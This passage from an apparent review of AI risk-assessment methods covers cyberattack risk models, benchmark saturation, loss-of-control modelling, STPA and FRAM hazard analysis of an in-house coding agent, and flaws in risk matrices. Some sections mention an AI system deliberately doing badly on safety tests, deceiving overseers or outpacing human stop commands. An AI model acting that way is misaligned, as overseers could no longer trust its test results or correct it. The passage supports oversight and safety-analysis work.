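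The two decreases probably reflect the method more than any change in the attacks. The estimators thought that the AI of 2025 might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is plausible, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Suppose the baseline for damage is at least $0.5 million, most likely $1 million and at most $19.5 million, which gives a mean of $4 million by the formula above. If an estimator keeps the best guess of $1 million but gives a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million, the mean falls by three quarters to $1 million, even though nobody has claimed that attacks became less harmful.

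Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each was asked for up to 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. They gave their estimates in two rounds, with a discussion led by experienced forecasters in between, so this was a modified Delphi study without full anonymity. The experts agreed fairly well on probabilities but much less on quantities such as the number of actors, where their disagreement grew as the AI became more capable. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure only a third as large.

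For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, which played five different cybersecurity specialists. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible ones. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the humans' did, perhaps because the five roles were too similar. They sometimes estimated that a more capable AI system would help attackers less than a weaker one would.

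Disagreements about each factor compound when the factors are multiplied. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of actors, the attempts and the damage were each 60% lower than the human experts', their product would be nearly 16 times smaller. In the small-business scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, their estimated increases are too low.

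Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They consider the models useful for comparisons, such as finding which stage of an attack AI helps most, and so where defenders should look first. But the models leave out defenders' possible uses of AI, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt it faster. They also assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI system. Both choices raise the estimates, while the cautious simulated experts lower them, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

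Uncertain numbers can still be worth publishing because they make disagreements specific. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may not notice that one means a 10% increase and the other a tenfold one. Others can also check whether the numbers turn out to be wrong. One of the ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per criminal group once AI masters BountyBench, and security companies should be able to see such a rise in their records. It would be harder to show that AI caused it, because AI systems and criminals' habits are changing at the same time. However, Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise, and people may repeat a number without the warning printed next to it.

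### The benchmarks a year later

The team considered about two dozen benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The team chose them partly because the best AI systems were still far from perfect scores, at 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

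The Cybench benchmark, at least in its usual form, no longer separates the strongest AI systems. *CT0* (2026), a paper on AI models for cybersecurity, reports that the best systems went from solving under 20% of Cybench's challenges to over 80% within two years. On a set of 33 challenges, one system solved 28 and another solved 27.

BountyBench's position is less clear. Its 12.5% figure dates from 2025 and is probably out of date, because scores elsewhere have risen quickly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) collects frontier cybersecurity results, but from four other benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93 on CVE-Bench and 83.6 on CyberGym, two of these four. The SaferAI team considered both in 2025, but switching to either now would soon lead to the same problem.

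The models' estimates have an upper limit because the experts gave no answers for AI systems more capable than the hardest task requires. Two systems that solve every task therefore get the same estimate, even if one is far more dangerous. Risk would be hardest to judge at saturation, when the best systems solve nearly every task, but the models would show it levelling off.

The best systems may not have reached that limit on Cybench. A challenge counts as solved in the recent scores if any of three attempts works, while the experts imagined a system that succeeds more than nine times in ten. The challenges that remain unsolved may also be the hardest. Cybench has a stricter form, with 171 smaller tasks and one attempt at each, on which the strongest system in *CT0* scored 56.1%. This form still distinguishes between systems, but the experts' estimates refer to whole challenges, so using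 it would mean asking them for new estimates.

The two benchmarks also don't measure the ability to deceive people, although phishing is the scenario with the largest increase, so the estimators had to guess from a system's technical skill how well it would write a misleading email. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online discussion of the approach, one participant doubted that benchmark scores were very informative about the potential impact of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Someone working on the models replied that relying on two benchmarks was probably their main limitation. The team is adding other indicators, including tests on simulated computer networks and analysis of what AI systems do during a task.

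### Whether loss of control can have a number

SaferAI designed its method for all the risks that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as systemic, including loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. Murray and colleagues argue that these risks are similar enough to cyberattacks for the method to apply, because each involves an actor, a series of steps and measurable harm. They don't claim this for slow and diffuse harms, such as those to the job market. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, and they note that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense because it cannot happen without AI.

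*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) argues that quantitative risk modelling fails at every stage when applied to loss of control. There is no established way to divide loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to take a frequency, and tests of whether an AI system is inclined to misbehave are too immature to use as indicators. Jakub Kryś, one of the paper's four authors, works at SaferAI and also helped write the report on the nine cyberattack models, so the two publications do not come from rival camps.

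The lack of agreed steps is a serious obstacle but perhaps a temporary one, since researchers have mapped possible paths before. Touzet and colleagues cite a 2017 model by A. M. Barrett and S. D. Baum that used fault trees to identify combinations of events that could lead to a catastrophe from superintelligent AI, though without probabilities. However, the steps in MITRE ATT&CK are backed by decades of records of real attacks. A gradual loss of control may also have no identifiable first event to start a chain from.

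Risk can sometimes be estimated without precedents. Nuclear engineers estimate the frequency of accidents that have never happened by combining the observed failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. An AI developer could try something similar using the rates of smaller failures, such as how often its monitoring misses a forbidden action. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank the hazards they identify because estimates from public information would seem better grounded than they are, but they think a developer with its own incident records could rank them.

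The immaturity of the tests is the hardest objection to answer, since an AI system that would escape control might also hide this from its testers. Suppose the tests point to a risk of 0.1%, and the risk is 10% if the system deliberately did badly on them. If there is a 5% chance that it did, the overall risk is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

More than four fifths of this comes from the possibility that the tests are misleading, and the 5% is a guess that the same tests cannot check. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and expect that it would outweigh every other factor if they added it to their models.

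Carlucci and colleagues argue against using a single figure for loss of control, and for now they have the better case. Writing out the steps can still help developers decide what to monitor, and Murray and colleagues consider that useful even before anyone adds numbers.

### Why other industries also set fixed requirements

Nuclear power and aviation have used probabilities for decades, but they also use deterministic requirements. A probabilistic analysis covers as many accidents as possible and estimates how often each would occur. A deterministic requirement specifies a particular accident that the design must survive, however unlikely, and the design either passes or fails.

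Probabilistic analysis of a nuclear plant has three levels. Engineers estimate how often the reactor core would be damaged, then how likely radioactive material would be to escape, and finally how it would affect people and the environment. They use the results to find which faults contribute most to the risk and decide where to spend money. The approach gained influence after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, where equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that older deterministic analyses were poorly suited to predict.

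Regulators kept the fixed requirements anyway. For example, a plant operator must show that the emergency cooling would still protect the core if a main coolant pipe broke and the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time. This applies even if such a break is estimated to be extremely rare, because the estimate could be wrong.

Aviation works in a similar way. The American limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. The limit is this strict because fleets are large and each aircraft has many parts that can go wrong. If 10,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, a fault at exactly that limit would occur about once every 33 years. Designers use such numbers to work out how reliable each system has to be. Yet an airliner must also be able to climb after losing an engine at the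 worst moment of take-off, even if its manufacturer can show that engines hardly ever fail.

Industries differ in how much they rely on probabilities. Banks rely on them heavily. A bank might calculate, for example, that it has a 95% chance of losing no more than $1 million in a day. That $1 million is its value at risk, which does not measure how much it could lose on the other 5% of days. Regulators therefore also make banks show that they could survive a specified crash or recession. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, relies on probabilities least. It does not accept them as grounds for certifying a submarine, because nobody can verify them, and requires measurements and test results instead.

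Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to use both approaches, with fixed requirements for the most severe risks, whose probability they say must be zero. No industry literally achieves zero probability. A reactor, for example, can pass every required test and still fail in a way that nobody specified. But fixed requirements do set a minimum that developers must meet even when their risk estimates are favourable.

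Even that minimum is difficult to set for a frontier AI model. Nuclear regulators can list a few severe accidents and use physics to predict the consequences. Developers can do neither for a general-purpose model, which has many uses and no blueprint, and may find ways around a rule that looked sound. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until such systems exist, fixed requirements are more practical for the equipment and procedures around a model than for the model itself. For example, a developer can test whether its staff can cut off a model's access to the company's computers within one minute, without estimating how likely they are to need to.

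## Systems-based hazard analysis

In systems-based hazard analysis, analysts study how people, organisations and technology act on one another, and look for dangers that remain even when each does its job. For example, a drill can show that a developer's staff are able to cut off a model's access within a minute, but not whether someone will give the order in time, or whether the person with the authority to give it will hear that something is wrong.

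*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) makes the central claim that accidents can come from interactions between parts that all meet their requirements. It supports this with an example from Washington State, where rental cars brought car ferries to a standstill. The rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device and the ships both worked as intended, but the ships moved the cars while their engines were off, so the cars were disabled and nobody could drive them ashore until enough tow trucks arrived.

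In a more serious case, an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. Thrust reversers help an aircraft stop but are dangerous in the air, so software prevented the pilots from using them until it registered a landing. According to *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017), the software checked for a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The runway was very wet, and the wheels slid over the water instead of spinning. The reversers did not come on until nine seconds after touchdown, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. The software met its specification, but the specification did not account for a landing like this one.

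### Methods that start from the parts

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly begin with components. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the components, the ways each can fail, and the effects of each failure. One component might be the lamp on the ferry's bridge that shows whether the bow door is shut. If the bulb dies, the captain gets no information from the lamp. If the lamp sticks on green, he may believe an open door is shut, which is worse, so the engineers might add another sensor.

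A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines how each point of a process could deviate from what its designers intended. If a pump is meant to move 100 litres of water a minute off the car deck, the team considers the cases of no flow, too little flow and flow in the wrong direction.

Both methods divide a system into pieces, examine each piece and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the pieces behave the same alone as they do in the whole, they don't affect one another through feedback loops, and analysts can examine their interactions two pieces at a time. Bulbs and pumps come close to meeting these conditions, but software and people often don't, and their mistakes don't follow the steady random pattern of bulb failures.

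The contrast is less sharp for HAZOP than for FMEA, because a deviation need not come from a failure. A team that discussed "reverse thrust later than intended" could have foreseen the Warsaw accident. But HAZOP needs a clear intention for each point in the process, which is hard to state for a general-purpose AI model. Carlucci and colleagues considered both methods for their study of AI systems inside a developer and chose neither. They also decided against bow-tie diagrams because these need an identifiable triggering event.

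Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, their method found all the causes of accidents that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Leveson developed the method, Thomas teaches it, and the comparisons they cite include presentations at MIT's workshops on it. A longer list of scenarios also isn't necessarily better. The most persuasive comparisons involved systems that had already had an accident the analysts didn't know about. In some of these, only the newer method led the analysts to the cause.

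### STPA in four steps

That method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. A controller is a person, team or program that makes decisions. It constrains other parts of the system through commands or decisions, called control actions, and the information it gets back is called feedback. The ferry's captain is a controller, the order to sail is a control action and the lamp is feedback. STPA calls the captain's belief about the state of the ship a process model. He acts on that belief, so a competent captain can give a dangerous order if the lamp is wrong.

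**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and then list the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. Here the hazard is that the ship is at sea with its door open. The cold water of the strait, which people would ordinarily call a hazard, is part of the surroundings. The company can't remove the water, but it can keep the ship in port until the door is shut.

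A hazard in this sense is never a broken part. "Lamp failure" is one possible cause of a hazard, and analysts who start from it may overlook others, such as a captain who sails without looking at the lamp. A hazard also can't be a state the system must be in to be useful, such as "ship at sea". Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, and avoiding the word "unsafe" because it doesn't specify the danger.

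Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, which here is that the ship must not be at sea with its door open. A second constraint is that if the ship does sail with its door open, the crew must notice and act before it capsizes.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers and what they control, with arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback. The same diagram can include a regulator, a board of directors and a piece of software.

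**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then ask whether each control action could lead to a hazard in any of four cases: the controller does not give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Each answer has to include the circumstances, because the order to sail is dangerous only in some of them.

Finally, the analysts develop loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe action could occur and how a hazard could arise even after a correct action. They examine the controller's decision, the feedback that informed it, how the order is transmitted, and how the recipient responds.

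### A small example: releasing a model

Suppose a company offers a chatbot that people ask about medicines, among other things. Its safety lead can approve a new model for release, delay it, or withdraw it after release. She relies on test results before the release and on user reports afterwards. (The company and all its numbers are invented.)

The loss is serious injury to people, and the hazard is public access to a model that recommends overdoses. The company can't control whether anyone follows the advice, so the analysts assume that someone will.

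| Question | Unsafe control action |
| --- | --- |
| Not given | The lead does not withdraw a released model that is recommending overdoses |
| Given wrongly | The lead approves a model that recommended overdoses in its tests |
| Wrong time or order | The lead approves a model that recommends overdoses before the tests on medicines have finished |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The lead delays a faulty model for repairs, then ends the delay before the repairs work |

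A complete analysis would apply all four questions to each of the three actions, which makes 12 cells. The hazard in some cells is not obvious. For example, delaying a sound model for too long costs money, but it also prolongs a hazard if the model it should replace is recommending overdoses.

The first unsafe action could happen in the following way. Users press a button to report a bad answer, and a program sorts the reports. Under its rules, it files wrong doses as "factual errors", along with wrong dates and misspelt names. Each week, the lead reads a summary of the reports under "dangerous content", a category meant for weapons and self-harm, and sees nothing unusual. The tests also missed the problem, because they covered one medicine at a time and the model makes its mistakes when people ask about two. The lead therefore believes that the model is safe and leaves it in use, even though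 users reported the problem and she read everything she received.

The resulting safety requirement is that any report that the model has recommended an overdose must reach the safety lead within one day, whatever its category. Staff can test this by submitting a made-up report and timing how long it takes to arrive. The requirement doesn't specify a method, so the engineers can add a new category, a second program or a person who reads the reports.

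The requirement also leaves confirmation as the longest delay. Suppose 40 people a day receive the bad advice. If news takes up to seven days to reach the lead, she needs two days to confirm it, and engineers need one day to restore the old model, up to 400 people receive the advice. The requirement cuts the whole process to at most four days, and the number of people to 160. Faster reporting could save only one more day, so the company should now look at the two days of confirmation.

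The hazard could persist for other reasons. The lead might see the right reports but assume the medical team is dealing with them. She might order the withdrawal while the engineer who receives such orders is on holiday. Or the engineers might withdraw the model from the company's website while a partner's app continues to use it. In the last two cases, the public still has access to the model even though the lead made the right decision.

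### Google's experience

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a real outage with much the same structure. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and a program automatically reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021, this program received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a new quota far below what the service was using. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

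The program processed the figure it received as its designers intended. They had focused more on how it calculated quotas than on where its information came from. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that analysts often find missing or inadequate feedback when they first draw a team's control structure. A typical diagram has 10 to 15 boxes, but in one case four were enough to show that a controller lacked the information it needed.

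The outage also shows why STPA's narrow sense of "hazard" is useful. The system was in a hazardous state for weeks before any harm occurred, so anyone looking for that state would have had time to correct it. An analyst who looks only for the last failure before an accident has much less time to act.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) summarises a pilot study in which Google tried STPA. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. Google judged that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if engineers had done it at the outset. Falzone and Treynor Sloss add that later analyses each took weeks of an engineer's time and together revealed hundreds of scenarios that Google could address before they caused outages.

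These results are encouraging, but they come from the people who promote the method at Google, and preventable incidents are easier to recognise afterwards than beforehand. Google can also check scenarios against detailed records of how its services behave. An AI developer using STPA on catastrophic risks would have fewer past incidents to check its results against.

### When the controller is a neural network

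Google's engineers could read the code that reduced the quotas, but a trained neural network has no comparable code that shows why it made a decision. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon nevertheless applied STPA to AI systems in *From Silos to Systems* (2024). Mylius cites their case studies of narrow, task-specific systems as examples of how unsafe control actions can lead to losses.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to a delivery drone that learned to fly by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. In a conventional drone, separate modules handle perception, route planning and steering, so analysts can examine each one's decisions. The trained network turns sensor readings directly into movements, so the paper instead divides the flight into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing.

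Senczyszyn and colleagues test each phase separately while varying the conditions, for instance with noisy sensors or winds of up to 40 miles an hour. They look for cases where the drone comes within 25 centimetres of an obstacle or misses its destination. If wind causes problems during landing, they can add more wind to the training and test again. Experiments thus replace much of the reasoning in STPA's fourth step. They acknowledge that this gives no formal guarantee of safety.

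The approach depends on a task with clear phases, such as a delivery flight. A general-purpose model that writes both code and legal advice has no such phases, so it is more practical to treat the AI as a single component in the control structure and study the organisation around it.

### Three methods applied to one coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues applied systems-based hazard analysis to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They studied a generic company, reconstructed from developers' public documents and from legislation, so they are not accusing any particular firm. They defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes that AI makes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm. They assumed that the company already had safeguards, including monitoring and human code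 review, and looked for the risks that remained.

The first method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), suits systems known mainly from documents. Analysts take a description of how a system should operate and check whether every responsibility has an owner, whether that owner gets feedback, and whether owners coordinate with each other. AI developers don't publish a single document of this kind, so the researchers compiled one from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and other public material.

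They found about 50 points on which the description was incomplete or inconsistent. The public documents are fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls but much vaguer about who governs them. Four responsibilities have no named owner:

- keeping the policy on the model's access to sensitive resources up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models
- pausing or restricting a model if confidence in it falls
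- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Some of these are legal duties. The documents also describe mechanisms that enforce rules but don't state who writes the rules, so it is unclear who is responsible for noticing when they become too loose. They name an officer who can allow temporary use of a model before a full audit, but they don't name anyone who can restrict its use again.

The companies may well have assigned these responsibilities internally, so Carlucci and colleagues treat the gaps as things for companies to disclose, not as proof that nobody is in charge. This makes STECA useful to a regulator, who can use it to ask a developer who holds each responsibility.

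The control structure for STPA, the second method, has three controllers: the company's safety and security staff, a software engineer, and the AI agent. The agent receives orders from the other two and acts on the company's code. The three controllers have seven control actions in total, and asking the four questions about each produces 28 cells. The researchers found 22 unsafe control actions, which filled 19 of the cells. They found none for the last question, about actions that stop too soon or go on too long.

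In the case discussed in most detail, the safety staff's stop command works, but they issue it only after the agent has produced something harmful. One explanation is that they see the danger but the company's approval procedure takes too long. Another is that the warning waits in a queue before it reaches them.

Testing only the command or only the model would miss this problem. The researchers derive a requirement that people be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the agent can carry it out. If they can't, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output until people catch up.

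Analysts using Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) describe the ordinary activities in a system, how each depends on the others, and how much each normally varies. They then consider what happens if several vary in the same direction at once while each stays within acceptable limits. Unlike STPA, FRAM doesn't require analysts to look for an unsafe decision or a correct one that fails to take effect.

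Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities, such as setting policies, writing code with the agent and reviewing the result. Their main finding is drift, in which exceptions to the access rules accumulate over several months and the agent writes more code, while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each change is reasonable by itself, but the changes all result from the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and growing trust in the agent, so the safeguards weaken together.

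In a hypothetical system with four independent safeguards that each catch 90% of serious mistakes, one mistake in 10,000 gets past all of them (0.1⁴ = 0.0001). If each safeguard's catch rate falls to 70%, 81 in 10,000 get through (0.3⁴ = 0.0081). The overall failure rate is then 81 times as high, even though none of the four declines looks alarming by itself.

The same problem occurs suddenly when the company gives the agent a newer model but its monitoring is still based on the old model's behaviour. In another pattern, slower than drift, the agent's code, tests and documentation accumulate and become the standard by which people judge its later work.

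The three methods complement one another. The STECA analysis shows that the public documents don't name anyone to keep the rules up to date, and the FRAM analysis shows what could happen if nobody does. Carlucci and colleagues suggest using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, so that each can build on the last. They haven't tested this order, because practical constraints made them run all three in parallel.

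### Language models as analysts

Answering STPA's four questions is repetitive, so language models are an obvious aid. Carlucci and colleagues used one to draft about 250 loss scenarios for their 22 unsafe actions, and a separate instance to group the scenarios into roughly 30 types. They warn that using a model may have influenced which scenarios they considered, and they describe the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

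*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to run the whole procedure. The model lists losses, hazards and controllers in free text. The tool then creates four slots for unsafe actions under each control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. Every unsafe action then gets a slot for a constraint that would prevent it. The slots keep the model from skipping a question, but they guarantee completeness only for the control actions already on the list. If the model overlooks a controller, the tool creates no slots for that controller's actions.

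Tetteh and colleagues note that such tools can cite safety standards that don't exist, produce constraints too vague to test, and leave no record of which prompt led to which result. To find these dangers systematically, they applied STPA to the tool itself and derived 29 rules. For example, the tool won't produce a PDF report or email it until the analysis passes automatic checks, unless an engineer overrides this and records a reason.

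In a small test of 20 adversarial cases, the 21 rules that govern the analysis itself raised the average safety score by 79%, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest did not raise it.

Models from five vendors generated lists of 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. The count depends on the system as well as the model, and it doesn't show how many of the actions are realistic. An engineer still has to check each one, which is likely to become the slowest part of the work.

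### Objections and replies

Two teams that analyse the same company will probably draw different control structures and so find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues admit this and describe their results as one defensible use of each method. They defend the methods for making people write down their judgements, which others can then challenge.

A stricter procedure can also reduce the differences. Thomas (2025) reports in *Developing STPA Scenarios* that a formal method for building loss scenarios made the work more rigorous and repeatable and frequently revealed unknown flaws, though it took people longer to learn. But this method improves only the fourth step. If one team leaves the partner's app out of the chatbot company's control structure, no procedure for the later steps will correct that omission.

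Some disagreement is only a matter of wording. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool reported complete disagreement between two models because they had used different names for the same controllers. The researchers later found 43 to 61 percentage points more agreement when they compared entries by meaning rather than by shared words.

A more serious weakness of the coding-agent study is that it relies on public documents, which describe how companies intend to work. FRAM is meant for analyzing work as people actually do it, and normally requires direct observation. Carlucci and colleagues had enough information to construct a plausible company, but they can't tell whether drift is happening at any real one. They reply that a developer could repeat the analysis with its own records. To let outsiders check the results, they suggest that companies publish summary figures, such as the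 number and age of exceptions to the rules, and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

None of the three methods shows which hazard to deal with first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the losses, then giving each STPA result the rank of the loss it traces back to. This works well when different hazards lead to different losses. In the coding-agent study, however, seven of the eight hazards can lead to a loss of human control, so a company that ranked this loss first would have seven hazards tied at the top. It would still need its own incident records to judge how likely each hazard is.

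FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it may miss dangers from an AI agent that deliberately works against its overseers. Carlucci and colleagues accept this limit but point out that none of their patterns requires a hostile agent, so a company should worry about drift even if its AI is well behaved. STPA is less restricted because it covers hazards whatever their cause, including deliberate deception. But listing deception as a cause doesn't show whether a particular model is inclined to deceive.

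The last difficulty is the effort STPA requires. Koessler and Schuett were concerned that it takes time to learn, and Google's experience supports this concern. Google's first three-day workshop on the full method filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most participants enjoyed it but didn't try STPA on their own systems afterward. Google has since added 30- and 60-minute tutorials and begun work on a self-paced course. Its engineers also teach the method to outsiders, for instance in Klein's *STPA for Software Workshop*.

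Mylius replies that a company can limit the analysis to the loss it fears most and develop scenarios only for the unsafe actions that lead to that loss. It still needs a detailed control structure, but it can reuse much of that structure for later models. He suggests a trial in which one or two people spend a few weeks learning STPA and then apply it to a single threat. The company would record their hours and compare the scenarios they find with those it already knew about.

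## Risk matrices and probability bands

Seven hazards tied at the top of the list in the study of the coding agent, and a company facing such a tie still has to decide which to deal with first. Many organisations would use a risk matrix for this.

### Building and reading a matrix

To build a matrix, an organisation chooses a period, such as the next five years, and divides likelihood and severity into bands, which form the rows and columns of a grid. It rates each cell, from low where both are small to high where both are large. For each risk, staff then describe a specific event, estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and mark the matching cell. They usually deal with the risks in the highest-rated cells first.

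The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of an internal security assessment, uses a five-by-five grid of likelihood and impact. Its companion document, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), gives the likelihood bands as below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. Each threshold is five times the one before. The top band starts at only 25% because the register mostly covers unlikely events. The impact score, from 1 to 5, reflects the worst effects on human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment.

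*Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, identifies a pandemic and the loss of drinking water as the most severe of the register's 95 risks. A pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, assuming that up to half the population falls ill. The loss of drinking water has moved up to 5 for impact because further analysis showed much greater effects on essential services than the government had expected. A national power cut also scores 5 for impact but is less likely.

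According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, the department responsible for a risk estimates its likelihood and impact, and outside experts challenge the estimates. Each dot on the grid represents a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after the department has discarded the highly unlikely ones. The dot for river flooding represents a two-week flood in a large urban area, and milder, more frequent floods have no dot. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the government plots only one point from each risk's curve.

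This grid can mislead readers because it gives the likelihood of malicious acts over two years, since such threats change quickly, and of all other risks over five. A cyberattack and a flood in the same column are therefore not equally likely over the same length of time. A cyberattack with a 4% chance in two years scores 3 for likelihood, but if the threat stayed constant, its chance over five years would be 1 − 0.96²·⁵, or about 10%, which would score 4. The 2023 edition can also mislead because the government combined some sensitive risks into groups and plotted the average of their scores. If one attack scored 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and another scored 5 and 1, their shared dot would be in the middle of the grid, far from the correct position of either attack.

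The British government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that does damage gradually over years, and assesses it by a separate method. AI therefore appears in the matrix mainly through its effect on other risks, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

### What Cox found wrong

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that risk matrices can rank risks in the wrong order. He also noted that organisations had adopted them widely with little rigorous research into whether they improve decisions.

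A grid with only two bands each way, divided at a 10% chance and a $10 billion loss, is enough to produce the error.

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 11% | $11 billion | $1.21 billion | Top |
| B | 9% | $95 billion | $8.55 billion | Below the top |

Risk B has about seven times the expected loss of risk A but a lower rating, because it falls just below the dividing line for probability and its rating doesn't reflect how far it exceeds the line for loss. This ranking is wrong even if expected loss is the wrong measure, as Kaplan and Garrick argued. B is almost as likely as A and would cause nearly nine times the loss, so hardly anyone would rather face B.

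The errors are worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, which is common because large disasters usually happen less often than small ones. Here are three more invented risks on the same grid.

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common and small | 12% | $0.5 billion | $60 million | Medium |
| In between | 9% | $8 billion | $720 million | Low |
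| Rare and large | 0.5% | $12 billion | $60 million | Medium |

The matrix gives its lowest rating to the risk with by far the largest expected loss, so anyone who follows it will always address that risk last. Choosing one of the three risks at random would give a one-in-three chance of addressing it first. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

Smaller cells reduce the problem but don't remove it. One cell might cover a 5% to 25% chance of losing $1 billion to $10 billion, and another a 1% to 5% chance of losing $10 billion to $100 billion. Expected losses range from $50 million to $2.5 billion in the first and from $100 million to $5 billion in the second, so knowing which cells two risks fall in isn't enough to tell which risk is larger. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in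 some cases under 10%.

He also argued that the ratings are a poor guide to spending. On the British scale, a safeguard that cuts the chance of a disaster from 24% to 6% removes three quarters of the risk but leaves the likelihood score at 4. Another that cuts it from 5.1% to 4.9% barely reduces the risk but lowers the score to 3. A manager whose targets depend on the scores has a reason to buy the second safeguard.

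Cox's last criticism is that the inputs are open to interpretation. Suppose a software fault would probably cost $1 million but has a one-in-a-hundred chance of costing $10 billion. If one assessor bands it by the likely cost and another by the worst case, they reach opposite ratings even though they agree on the facts. The British rule about reasonable worst cases narrows the choice, but someone still has to decide which scenarios are too unlikely to count.

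*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) builds on this work and argues for replacing matrices with fully quantitative assessment. The numbers on an ordinal scale show only order, so arithmetic on them can mislead. Suppose each one-point increase in the likelihood or harm score means five times as much likelihood or harm. A risk that scores 3 and 3 then has the same expected harm as one that scores 1 and 5, but organisations that multiply the scores rate the first 9 and the second 5.

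### The case for matrices

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that matrices have many limitations but values them mainly for the process of filling them in, which keeps a workshop focused and produces results quickly. He thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. If two engineers place the same risk three cells apart, each has to explain what event they had in mind, and they may find they were thinking of different events.

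Bands also work when data is scarce. An expert might reasonably say that an event that has never happened has a 1% to 5% chance, but nobody could defend an estimate of 3.7% over one of 4.1%. The simulations of AI-assisted cyberattacks needed crime statistics, benchmarks and dozens of estimates from each expert. A company that has one afternoon to assess ten risks can't do that for each of them.

This is a good defence of using a matrix for a first sort of risks, but a weaker defence of using it to make the final decision. Organisations are most tempted to do the latter in risk evaluation, the stage for which Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended matrices. Cox did not tell people to abandon matrices, but advised them to explain the judgements built into each one. Organisations can avoid much of the damage by keeping the original estimates next to the ratings. Anyone who could see "9%,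 $95 billion" would be unlikely to put that risk second. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws lessons from a review of the method behind the British register, also recommends building scenarios to explore uncertainty, which a single dot on a matrix conveys badly.

### A taxonomy, pathways and a matrix in one method

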